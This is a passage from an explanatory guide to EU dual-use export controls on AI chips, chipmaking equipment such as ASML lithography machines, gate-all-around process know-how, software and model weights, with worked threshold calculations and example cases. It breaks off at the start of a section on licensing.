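Twenty links of 28 gigabits per second each would be enough, since 20 × 28 = 560. Both conditions concern how much data the chip can move in and out, not how fast it computes.

For boards and other equipment that contain FPGAs, 3A502.i uses a measure of size. An FPGA consists largely of lookup tables, small blocks of memory that each take several inputs and can stand in for any simple logic circuit. The exporter adds up the inputs of all the lookup tables, and the equipment is listed if the total is 1.8 million or more. The European Commission's example is a board with two FPGAs, each with 150,000 tables of six inputs:

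2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

This board is exactly at the threshold, so it is listed. The entry applies only if the user can reconfigure the logic, so it does not cover a board whose manufacturer has locked the FPGAs into a fixed function. Some FPGAs contain dedicated AI processors, and the exporter has to calculate TPP for those as well.

### How the US thresholds differ

The United States uses the same measure of performance in its entry for AI chips, 3A090, but combines it with other conditions. The thresholds below date from October 2023. Performance density is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors.

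| US paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The first threshold is lower than the EU's, so the A100, the RTX 4090 and the L40S are all on the US list. A European company whose L40S servers are below 6,000 may therefore still need a US re-export licence, depending on the destination.

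The density conditions catch small, efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to get the computing power of larger ones. Nvidia's L4, a compact data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a chip area of about 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a.2. The 2025 text of 3A501 has no density condition, and the L4 is far below that entry's threshold.

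The US entry exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Without this exemption, the RTX 5080 would be listed, because its density is about 9.5. The exemption doesn't cover chips above 4,800, so gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 are on the US list. Under the EU's 2025 text, a chip's marketing makes no difference, whatever its performance.

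Manufacturers design products to stay below these thresholds. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1, and a density of about 2.9, just below the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. The RTX 5090 D, the version of the RTX 5090 gaming card made for China, has a TPP of about 4,750. A chip below the thresholds can still need a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need one to sell the H20 to China.

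The US government added two more figures in January 2026, a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can exchange data with its main memory. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials decide case by case on licences for chips below both figures, for destinations that include China and Macau. Previously, officials were expected to refuse most such applications. The rule's conditions are meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States and to protect the supply of chip manufacturing capacity.

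These figures separate the listed chips that may get a licence for China from those that almost certainly won't, but they don't determine whether a chip is listed. Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, qualifies for case-by-case review with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI300X just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of 5,300. The B200 exceeds both limits. Annex I doesn't divide listed chips this way, so a chip with a TPP of 6,100 has the same entry number as one with a TPP of 36,000. The national authority that decides on the licence also decides whether to treat them differently.

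The United States also lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips stacked next to an AI processor, even when it is exported separately. The 2025 text of 3A501 doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory.

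## How to tell whether chipmaking equipment and know-how are listed

Few AI chips come from European companies, but the leading ones all depend on European machines. Nvidia and AMD design their accelerators mainly in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. EU export law doesn't cover a shipment of chips from Taiwan to Singapore, so the chip entry mostly affects European resellers and server builders, such as the Finnish company. EU export law matters more for the machines, because ASML, based in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC uses to make chips like the H100.

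A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film and coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine then projects part of the circuit onto the coating from a patterned plate called a mask, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. The factory cleans the wafer and repeats the process dozens of times. ASML dominates lithography. The Dutch company ASM International makes deposition machines, and IMS Nanofabrication in Austria makes machines that write the patterns onto masks.

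Most of this equipment is listed in 3B001, which comes from Wassenaar, or 3B501, which contains the additional commitments. Both entries also cover "specially designed components and accessories", so a mirror that the German company Zeiss makes for an EUV machine is listed too. Zeiss can send the mirror to ASML in Veldhoven without a licence, but ASML needs a licence to send a spare to Taiwan.

The thresholds below come from the 2025 text, so an exporter has to check each one against the 2026 edition.

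### The lithography test

Under 3B001.f.1, a machine that projects patterns onto wafers is listed if its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (nm). It is also listed if it can print features of 45 nm or less, calculated with this formula:

Smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone gives finer detail. The 0.35, called the K factor, accounts for how far real manufacturing falls short of the optical limit.

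ASML's most advanced machines apart from EUV use 193 nm light. They fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. For one of these immersion machines:

193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50.0 nm

That is above 45 nm, so 3B001 doesn't cover the machine. The 45 nm condition doesn't cover any other water-immersion machine either, because the optical properties of water limit the aperture to about 1.44, and even that would give 46.9 nm.

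Entry 3B501.f.1 has the same 45 nm limit but a K factor of 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure:

193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

The same machine now passes the resolution test easily. The new result is also closer to the 38 nm resolution that ASML advertises for its immersion machines.

3B501 covers a machine with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer only if it meets the resolution threshold and also has a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Chipmakers can get around the machine's resolution limit by splitting a dense pattern into several exposures with wider gaps, each printed in the gaps of the others, but the chip fails if the exposures don't line up. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre chips this way without EUV machines.

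### ASML's machines compared

The table uses the wavelengths, apertures and overlay figures that ASML has published for its machines. All lengths are in nanometres.

| Machine | Type | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature (factor 0.35) | Smallest feature (factor 0.25) | Dedicated chuck overlay | Listed (2025 text)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1470 | Dry | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 | Not needed | No |
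| NXT:1980Di | Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 | 1.6 | No |
| NXT:2000i | Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 | 1.4 | Yes, 3B501 |
| NXT:2050i | Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 | 1.0 | Yes, 3B501 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, both entries |
| EXE:5200B | EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, both entries |

EUV machines need no calculation, because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, far below the 193 nm limit in both entries. They would be on the EU list even if the 500 series didn't exist. In practice, 3B501.f added the newer immersion machines.

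An exporter can use the wrong value for either the wavelength or the aperture. The wavelength that counts is that of the light source, so 193 nm light is still counted as 193 nm even if water shortens it to about 134 nm before it reaches the wafer. Many machines have an adjustable aperture, and 3B501 requires the exporter to use the maximum value.

Overlay is the easiest figure to get wrong, because ASML publishes two kinds. Entry 3B501 uses the single-machine figure, which is 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i. Matched machine overlay compares patterns printed by two different machines and is always worse. For the NXT:2000i it is 2.0 nm, which would wrongly suggest that the machine falls outside the entry.

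The NXT:1980Di is harder to classify because its published overlay of 1.6 nm is a guaranteed limit, and a well-adjusted machine may achieve an overlay below 1.50 nm in practice. Entry 3B501 refers to the "maximum" overlay value, which fits the guaranteed limit better than the machine's best result. For AI chips, the European Commission explained that the manufacturer's highest claim counts, but it didn't explain which overlay figure to use. If ASML or another company has upgraded a 1980Di since its first sale, the exporter should use the machine's present specifications, because the original brochure may no longer be accurate.

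A machine outside 3B501 may still need a licence if it is exported from the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its national control list. That probably explains why lithography equipment was still on the Dutch list that Lester summarised in July 2026. A German chipmaker selling its used 1980Di to a buyer in Asia would not need a licence under the 2025 text of Annex I. But it would have to check Germany's national list, and the German authority could still require a licence based on the Dutch list.

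An American restriction can't add a machine to Annex I or remove one, though ASML may have to comply with both US and EU rules. The Dutch government first restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies*. That pressure has continued, and after EU trade ministers met on 30 November 2026, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič raised concerns about the US Match Act, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about who decides Europe's trade policy towards China.

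### Deposition and etching

Several entries for deposition and etching are hard to follow without knowing how the newest transistors work. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In the H100 and B200, the gate touches the channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate completely surrounds the channel, which is usually a stack of very thin silicon sheets. Surrounding the channel reduces the current that leaks through when the switch is off, so designers can make transistors smaller without wasting as much power.

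Making one takes three unusual steps, and 3B501 covers machines for each:

1. **Growing the stack.** The factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. Entry 3B501.a.4 covers machines for this that have a chamber for cleaning the wafer surface first and a growth chamber designed to run below 685 °C.
2. **Freeing the sheets.** An etching machine removes the silicon-germanium and leaves the silicon sheets suspended. Under 3B501.k.1, the machine is listed if it can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.
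3. **Wrapping the gate.** Atomic layer deposition builds up a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time, so it can coat the underside of a sheet as evenly as the top. Entry 3B501.n.1.c covers certain machines that deposit titanium aluminium carbide, a metal layer that helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches.

The other etching paragraph, 3B501.k.2, covers machines that cut straight down to make deep, narrow holes. To be covered, a machine must have pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. An etcher with the first two features but only 16 temperature elements is not covered by this paragraph.

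Most of the remaining deposition paragraphs deal with the wiring that connects the transistors. They cover particular ways of depositing tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium, and of filling the gaps between wires with insulation. Some describe a sequence of steps. For example, a machine falls under 3B501.n.7.d only if it is designed to deposit a cobalt or ruthenium layer and then copper in separate chambers, without exposing the wafer to air in between.

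These paragraphs list machines by the process the manufacturer designed them for, regardless of speed or output. Entry 3B501.n.6, for example, covers equipment designed to deposit ruthenium from an organometallic compound (one with the metal bonded to carbon) while the wafer is between 20 and 500 °C. The entry sets no minimum wafer size, so it can cover a small laboratory machine as well as one for a large factory.

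Suppose a Finnish company sells a deposition machine for putting protective coatings on lenses, but a customer could load it with a ruthenium compound. If nothing in the design, the manual or the supplied settings is meant for ruthenium, the machine is probably outside 3B501.n.6, because the paragraph covers what a machine is designed for, not everything it could be used for. Selling the same machine with a ruthenium supply kit would change the answer. The company should keep its design documents, since they are its best evidence of what it designed the machine to do.

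### Masks and inspection

The list covers masks as well as the machines that use them. Entry 3B501.l covers EUV masks for any integrated circuit if they are made on the mirrored plates described in 3B001.j, unless 3B001.g already covers them. Such a mask for an ordinary phone processor therefore needs a licence, even though the finished processor may not. Entry 3B501.m covers pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, if they are specially designed for EUV.

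Entry 3B001.f.3 covers machines that draw patterns on masks with a focused beam of electrons, ions or laser light. One way to meet the entry is to have a beam spot smaller than 65 nm and place the image to within 17 nm.

The inspection entry in the 2025 text, 3B503, mainly concerns reverse engineering, although its place in the list suggests otherwise. It covers scanning electron microscopes that can photograph a chip in images of more than 200 million pixels and join them almost seamlessly, if they meet four further conditions. Under a Note, this includes equipment for "chip design recovery", or working out a competitor's circuit from the finished chip. Another Note excludes microscopes that accept the standard boxes in which factories carry wafers, so most microscopes that chipmakers use to check their own production are outside the entry. The matching software entry, 3D507, covers programs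 that turn such images back into a circuit layout.

The 2026 edition added equipment to 3B501 in four areas, according to AEB:

- **Deposition of molybdenum and ruthenium.** In very narrow wires, these metals can carry current better than copper or tungsten, partly because they need little or no lining. Ruthenium deposition was already in 3B501.n.6, so the addition presumably covers other processes. Bollhalder mentions atomic layer deposition.
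- **EUV lithography.** EUV machines themselves were on the list already, so this is probably equipment that works alongside them.
- **EUV masks.** The Brussels Times describes the additions as equipment for developing and inspecting masks. Inspection is valuable because a single defect on a mask can appear on every chip that the factory prints with it.
- **Single-wafer cleaning.** These machines clean wafers one at a time, which gives better control than washing a batch together and helps to protect structures that are only a few nanometres wide.

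A manufacturer of cleaning equipment can't tell whether its machine is listed until it has read the conditions in the 2026 text, even if the machine is a simple kind that is common in laboratories.

### Know-how for gate-all-around chips

Chipmaking know-how can be listed even if no chip or machine is exported with it. Entry 3E001 covers "technology", meaning specific information, for developing or producing the equipment in 3B and the chips in 3A. This includes ASML's engineering drawings for an EUV machine and detailed design data for an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more.

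Entry 3E505 covers technology for developing or producing any integrated circuit with gate-all-around transistors, whatever the chip's performance. A phone processor with these transistors may be unlisted, so it can be exported without a licence, while exporting the instructions for making it requires one. This difference makes sense if the aim is to protect a manufacturing capability, because a factory that can make the phone processor already has much of what it needs to make an AI chip.

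The Notes to 3E505 set three boundaries. The first is that the entry includes "process recipes", meaning the conditions and parameters for a single step, such as the gas, pressure, temperature and time for an etch. If an engineer at imec, the chip research centre in Leuven, emails the recipe for freeing the silicon sheets to a partner in South Korea, she is exporting listed technology, even though the recipe covers only one step out of hundreds.

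3E505 doesn't cover maintenance or tool qualification, which means showing that a newly installed machine works as it should. A technician from a Dutch equipment maker can therefore explain to a Korean customer how to replace a worn valve without coming under this entry. The boundary is less clear when the technician runs test wafers, because that also requires a recipe. The exclusion should apply if the recipe is used only to show that the machine meets its specification, but probably not if the customer gets a tuned recipe to use in production, even during the same visit.

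A process design kit is the software package that a chip manufacturer gives its customers so that their designs follow the rules of its factory. 3E505 doesn't cover these kits unless they include libraries (collections of ready-made circuit blocks) "implementing functions or technologies" for items in 3A001 or 3A501. The exclusion exists because chip designers can't work without the kits, and controlling them all would affect every company that designs a gate-all-around chip.

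That exception is difficult to apply to AI chips. Nearly every kit comes with a library of basic logic circuits, which a designer could use to build a chip with a TPP above 6,000. If that were enough to trigger the exception, the exclusion would cover hardly any kits. It is more sensible to count only blocks made for a listed kind of chip, such as circuits designed to work close to absolute zero, which are listed in 3A501.a.15. A ready-made block for multiplying matrices in AI accelerators is a doubtful case, and a company that includes one in its kit should ask the authority.

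Entry 3E001 has a similar exclusion for design kits, but the exception to that exclusion mentions only 3A001. 3E001 therefore does not cover a kit for older transistors that includes blocks for chips that operate near absolute zero, while 3E505 would cover a gate-all-around kit with the same blocks. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

### Design and mask software

Two software entries cover the work that comes before manufacturing. Unlike 3E505, both have a source digit of 0, so they come from Wassenaar's ordinary list.

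Entry 3D006 covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. Engineers first describe what a chip's logic does in each clock cycle, and software then converts this description into a layout, a file of shapes for the masks. A program specially designed for developing gate-all-around chips is listed if it is also specially designed either to do this conversion or to optimise rules for power or timing.

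Whether design software is listed depends largely on how an authority reads "specially designed". The largest suppliers, including the German group Siemens, sell programs that work with many kinds of transistor. A supplier could argue that such a program isn't specially designed for any one of them. The argument is much weaker for a separate module that only handles gate-all-around designs. Companies that sell the two together should classify the module by itself first.

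Entry 3D003 covers "computational lithography" software for EUV masks. At the scale of chip circuits, light blurs and bends around edges, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong shape on the wafer. The software predicts the distortion and calculates a mask pattern that will print correctly.

Software specially designed for the masks of 193 nm immersion machines is outside 3D003, even if the customer owns a listed machine such as the NXT:2000i. The software's supplier still has to check 3D001, because that entry covers software specially designed for developing or producing equipment in 3B, and 3B001 includes some of the masks that immersion machines use. Software that runs the NXT:2000i is in 3D002 if it is specially designed for that use.

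## How to tell whether software, technical data or an AI model is listed

A company can export a listed item without shipping anything. If the Finnish company emails the circuit-board design of its H100 server to a factory in Malaysia, the email is an export, and the design is probably listed. The AI model that the customer will run on the server almost certainly isn't listed, because no entry in the 2025 text names trained models.

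The exporter has to determine whether the transfer counts as an export, whether an entry covers the file, and whether one of the general exceptions exempts it. The entries and definitions below are from the 2025 text.

### When sending a file is an export

Under Article 2 of the Regulation, exporting includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and making it available to someone outside. The exporter therefore has to check both where a file is going and who can open it.

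Suppose a chip designer in Munich keeps its files on a server in Frankfurt and gives an engineer in Bangalore a login. The files stay in Germany, but the company has made them available to someone outside the EU. The definition doesn't mention downloading, so carelessly opening a folder to the whole corporate group can be an export. If an in-house chatbot answers the engineer's question with details from a listed design document, the company has also transmitted technology to her, even though nobody sent her a file.

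The rules on storage abroad are less clear. If the Munich company backs up its designs on a server in Virginia, it has sent them outside the EU, even if only its German staff can use the server. US rules exempt such storage if the data is encrypted end to end and some other conditions are met. The EU Regulation has no matching exemption, so a company should ask its authority before relying on encryption.

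Showing a listed design to a colleague from outside the EU while she is in Munich is not an export under the Regulation, whereas the United States treats the same kind of disclosure on its own soil as a "deemed export" to her home country. Under the Regulation, it is an export if she takes the file to her home country or opens it from there. Separate rules on technical assistance can apply to help given to a visitor who lives outside the EU, if the authority has warned of a weapons-related use.

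### Which information counts as technology

Technology, as the list uses the term, can take the form of technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The European Commission defines the terms below in Annex I. The examples are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | All stages before serial production, including design research, prototypes and layouts | The layout of an AI chip |
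| Production | All stages of manufacture, including assembly, inspection and testing | The procedure for testing finished chips |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing | A repair manual for a server |
| Required | Only the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, characteristics or functions | The design of the chip's matrix-multiplying units |
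| In the public domain | Available with no restrictions on passing it on, apart from copyright | A paper that anyone can download and share |
| Basic scientific research | Work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim as its main purpose | A study of how electrons move through a new material |

Under the General Technology Note, technology is controlled if it is *required* for the development, production or use of listed goods, as the individual entries specify. For an AI chip, that means the parts of the design that bring it to a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000, such as the matrix units and the circuits that keep them supplied with data. A drawing of the mounting holes for the chip's heat sink is not "required", so a company can send it to a metalworking shop in Turkey without a licence.

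Required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to unlisted goods. If a designer reuses the matrix units of a large accelerator in a small camera chip, the design of those units is still listed, even if the camera chip is not.

The note then releases four kinds of information:

- the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are unlisted or whose export the authority has already authorised
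- information in the public domain
- basic scientific research
- the minimum needed for a patent application

A licence for the server therefore also lets the Finnish company send the customer the installation manual. The licence covers the full circuit diagrams only if the customer needs them to maintain or repair the server.

Governments interpret "use" differently. The US authorities count information as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities in the definition, so a repair manual alone would not qualify. The EU list appears not to require all six. One telecommunications entry, 5E001.a, covers technology for "use" but excludes operation, an exclusion that would make little sense if every activity had to be present. A European exporter should therefore assume that covering one activity is enough.

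The research and publication exceptions are narrower than many academics expect. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on a form of bird flu that could spread between mammals. A court agreed in 2013 that the work was too practical in its aim to count as basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds and left the main question open. The definition of the public domain covers information that *has been* made available, so the first publication of listed technology may need a licence. A university group designing an AI chip with a start-up would find it hard to call the work basic research. A draft paper shared with a co-author in Canada is not yet in the public domain.

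### The exceptions for software

Software has its own General Software Note, which overrides the software entries in Categories 1 to 9. It releases software in any of three situations:

- **Retail software:** The supplier sells it from stock without restriction, and users can install it without much help.
- **Public-domain software:** Anyone who has it may pass it on.
- **Software for a licensed item:** It is the minimum object code needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export the authority has authorised. Object code is the compiled form that a machine runs, so the exception covers a server's firmware but not the source code.

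The two general notes contain different exceptions. The retail exception applies only to software, and the exceptions for basic research and patent applications apply only to technology. Encryption software can qualify for the public-domain exception, but not for the retail or object-code exceptions.

Open-source software normally qualifies as public-domain, even though it remains under copyright. The test is whether recipients may pass the program on. A licence that forbids some uses, such as surveillance, probably leaves the program in the public domain, because it limits what people do with the program and not whom they give it to. A program is not in the public domain if its licence requires the supplier's approval before each transfer.

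### What follows from a listed chip or server

When a chip or server is listed, some of the related software and technology is listed too. The table shows which entries apply. APP stands for Adjusted Peak Performance, the older 64-bit measure.

| Hardware | Software to develop or produce it | Technology to develop or produce it | Technology to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more (3A501.a.16) | Not in 3D001 | 3E001 | Not in 3E001 |
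| Card or server containing such a chip (4A507) | 4D001.a | 4E001.a | 4E001.a |
| Computer with an APP above 70 (4A003) | 4D001.a | 4E001.a | 4E001.a |
| Computer with an APP above 24 and up to 70, otherwise unlisted | 4D001.b | 4E001.b | Not in 4E001 |

Entry 3D001, in the first row, does not cover a program specially designed to lay out AI accelerators, although 3E001 covers the layouts it produces. 3D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing certain electronics, but its range starts at 3A001.b, just after the general-purpose chips in 3A001.a, and the only item it names from 3A501 is a type of signal amplifier. If the program is specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, it may fall under 3D006. The omission from 3D001 looks deliberate, because that entry also leaves out software for ordinary listed chips.

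Entry 4D001.a covers software specially designed or modified for developing an accelerator card or server that contains a listed chip. An authority might argue that it also closes the gap for software used to design the chip itself, because designing the chip is part of developing the server. That argument is weak because entry 4A507 covers computers, assemblies and components that *contain* a listed chip, and a bare chip does not contain one.

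Neither 4D001.a nor any other entry in 4D covers software just because someone needs it to *use* a listed server. So drivers, job schedulers and training programs are not listed on this ground, even if they run only on H100s. Instructions for using the server can be listed under 4E001.a, unless the customer needs them for basic operation or maintenance of a licensed machine.

4A507 has no performance threshold of its own, so it is hard to say which parts of a server's design are "required". A sensible answer is the parts that make the listed chips work in the machine, such as the power supply to the accelerators, the fast links between them and perhaps the cooling, but not the shape of the steel case. On that reading, the board design in the email to Malaysia is probably listed.

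As the last row of the table shows, a server's design data can be listed even when the server is not. A server with eight A100s has an APP of about 47 with the lower weighting, which is below the hardware limit of 70 but above the limit of 24 for the technology to develop or produce such a computer. Under these entries, a company could sell the server to Brazil without a licence but still need one to send the design data to a factory there. With four A100s, the APP is 23.4, so the design data falls just below the limit.

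Chip designers have a similar problem with 3E002, which covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores even if the finished chip is unlisted. One way a core can qualify is to have at least 32-bit arithmetic and produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. A core with two 256-bit vector units can produce eight, and many modern server processors have at least that. The entry also covers cores with at least 32-bit arithmetic that produce more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle, but formats that hold only whole numbers don't count. A small AI chip that works purely with integers may therefore not meet the fixed-point condition. Designs for old manufacturing processes, with features of 0.13 micrometres or more and no more than five metal layers, are exempt.

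### Are model weights listed?

A trained AI model consists of code and a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its output. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the weights are often the most valuable part, because the design of the code is often public or easier to copy than the training.

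No entry in the 2025 text names model weights. Summaries of the 2026 edition by AEB and The Brussels Times list new chips, chipmaking equipment and other items, but no AI models. Summaries may omit entries, so a developer would still need to check the 2026 text. The national lists in the Commission's July 2026 compilation don't appear to cover weights either, and neither the Commission nor any licensing authority seems to have said publicly how it would classify model weights.

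Weights could still be listed if they counted as software or technology under some existing entry. Annex I defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Read literally, this definition excludes weights alone, because a file of weights contains numbers and the instructions for using them are in the code. An authority could reply that code and weights make up one working program and that splitting them into two files shouldn't change the result. Some file formats also combine the two.

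This debate makes no difference for a general-purpose model. Even if the whole model is software, it is listed only if an entry covers it, and the software entries in Categories 3 and 4 mostly cover only software specially designed for a listed purpose. A model trained to answer questions, write code and summarise documents isn't specially designed for making EUV masks, although it may help an engineer who makes them.

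Weights don't qualify as technology merely because they resemble technical data. Annex I gives "models", "algorithms" and "tables" as examples of technical data, and a file of weights could be described as a very large table. But the information must also be necessary for developing, producing or using particular goods. Entry 4E001.a covers technology for using a listed server, and although the server uses the weights, it needs no particular weights to operate. The weights also have no effect on the server's TPP, so they aren't "required" for its controlled performance.

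A specialised model, by contrast, may be listed under 3D003. Chipmakers can train a neural network to do the computational lithography for EUV masks, and the entry does not exempt software that learned this task from data. If the developer sends only new weights to a customer who already has the code, an authority would probably treat the weights as part of the same program. It could also argue that they are technology required for producing EUV masks.

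A model can also contain listed information. Suppose a company trains a language model on its confidential recipes for gate-all-around chips, and the model can repeat them on request. Sending the model's weights to South Korea could amount to sending the recipes, which 3E505 covers, even though nobody could read the recipes by opening the weights file. No published rule sets how reliably a model must reproduce the information before this applies. The company should test what the model reveals and keep the results.

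The US Bureau of Industry and Security did create an entry for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights), with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Exporting them required a licence for every destination, including close allies, with some exceptions. The bureau argued that any export increases the risk of theft, and that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It wanted the weights to be stored abroad only under strict security conditions.

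Exporters never had to comply with the rule. They had until 15 May 2025 to do so, but on 13 May the US government announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The episode is still some evidence about Annex I. The US list already had its own 4E001, drawn from the same Wassenaar text, but the bureau thought a new entry was necessary. It also called AI models "software programs" but gave the entry the letter E, for technology. If the agency that wrote the control had trouble classifying weights, the older EU definitions are unlikely to settle whether they are software or technology.

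Unlisted model weights can still need a licence under the catch-all controls, for example if the authority tells the developer that the buyer may use the model in a chemical weapons programme. Some governments, including those of Flanders and Wallonia, also require a licence if the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Whether a developer needs a licence can therefore depend on where it is based.

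### Encryption and hacking tools

Many AI products contain encryption, which has its own part of the list (Category 5, Part 2). This part generally covers products that use a symmetric key longer than 56 bits to keep data confidential. The common AES standard uses keys of at least 128 bits.

Entry 5D002, which covers encryption software, is most likely to affect AI developers when they sell closed software for running a model on the customer's own machines. If the program has its own encryption for users' prompts and answers, it may be listed. Encryption used only for checking passwords or signatures doesn't count, and a separate note exempts many mass-market products. Encrypting a file of weights before sending it doesn't make the file encryption software.

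AEB reports that the 2026 edition added "certain libraries" in the area of information security. These are presumably collections of encryption code that other programs use. Widely used open-source libraries should still qualify for the public-domain exception, but a developer whose product includes a proprietary library should read the new wording before the next delivery.

The entry for hacking tools, 4D004, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". Intrusion software evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes the device run instructions supplied from outside. The entry doesn't list intrusion software itself.

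A general coding model that can also write an attack program is probably outside 4D004, because its developer did not specially design it for that. This changes if a company modifies the model to produce attacks that evade antivirus software and sells it with a system for launching them. Technology for *developing* intrusion software is listed separately, in 4E001.c, so a detailed guide to building an attack can also need a licence. That entry exempts reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it and sharing information to deal with a cyber incident. A security team can therefore use a model to find a flaw in a Japanese company's product and send the company the details without a licence under that entry.

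### Five cases

A start-up in Eindhoven that is developing an AI chip with a TPP of 9,000 needs an authorisation to send the layout of its matrix units to a contractor in India, because 3E001 covers technology required for developing a listed chip. The chip doesn't have to exist yet, since development includes everything before serial production. A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove the requirement, and it confirms that the files are not in the public domain. The start-up also needs an authorisation if it keeps the files in Eindhoven and gives the contractor remote access. If the chip's TPP were 4,000, 3E001 would not cover the files on the basis of 3A501.a.16, but the start-up would still have to check 3E002.

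**A general machine-learning library.** PyTorch, a free library for building and training neural networks, is not listed. It isn't specially designed to develop listed computers, and 4D001.a doesn't cover software that is only for using them. Its open-source licence also puts it in the public domain. A company's private version would not be in the public domain, but it still wouldn't be specially designed to develop listed computers. The company should check any encryption it has added, and classify separately any module for designing accelerator boards.

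**A published open-weight model.** A developer in Paris has posted a general-purpose model's weights online, and anyone may download and share them. Sending a copy to Brazil needs no authorisation under Annex I, because no entry covers the model. Even if an authority found one that did, the public-domain exceptions for software and technology would exempt the model. Those exceptions would not apply if the licence barred users from passing the weights on. They also don't cover earlier versions that the developer has kept private, and it is unclear whether they cover the act of publishing. These limits hardly matter for a general-purpose model, which no entry covers, but the developer of a specialised model that fits an entry should ask the authority *before* posting it.

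**Closed weights sent to a foreign subsidiary.** The same developer sends unpublished weights to its subsidiary in Singapore. The Regulation makes no exception for transfers within a corporate group, so this would be an export if the weights count as software or technology. But a general-purpose model is not listed, so the developer needs no authorisation under Annex I. This conclusion is less secure than the previous one because it rests entirely on the absence of an entry. The developer should also check what else it is sending, especially encryption software and technical data about its servers. If any of that is listed, the developer may be able to use an authorisation for transfers within a corporate group.

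**A foreign customer renting listed chips in an EU data centre.** A company in Dubai rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and trains a model on them over the internet. The listed chips never leave Sweden, so the data centre doesn't export them. The rule on making items available electronically applies only to software and technology, and computing time is neither. The customer can download the finished weights without an authorisation if the model is ordinary. Any software that the data centre lets the customer download needs a separate check.

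Renting out chips in a data centre is not an export, even though the customer gets nearly everything it would have got by buying them. That similarity is a good argument for changing the law. Under the current law, the better argument for control is that the data centre provides technical assistance, which the Regulation defines broadly enough to include "any other technical service". No EU authority appears to have said whether renting out chips counts as such a service. If it does, the data centre would still normally need an authorisation only if the authority had told it about a possible weapons-related use, or if it knew of one and the authority then decided to require a licence. Sanctions can cover services directly, and in October 2025 the EU restricted AI and high-performance computing services for Russian customers.

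The Commission could not close this gap by adding an entry to Annex I, because the definition of export is in the Regulation itself, and Parliament and the Council would have to change it. When the Commission opened its 2026 consultation on the Regulation, it said changes may be needed to address emerging security threats, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

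## How to get permission to export a listed item

Exporters don't always have to apply for a licence to export a listed item. Suppose a server maker in Dresden has sold the same rack to customers in Norway, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China. The rack is listed because it holds several servers with eight H100s each. The company can send the Norwegian order under a standing permission. For the other three it has to apply to BAFA, the German licensing authority, and for the UAE and China it also needs an American licence.

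### Transfers within the EU

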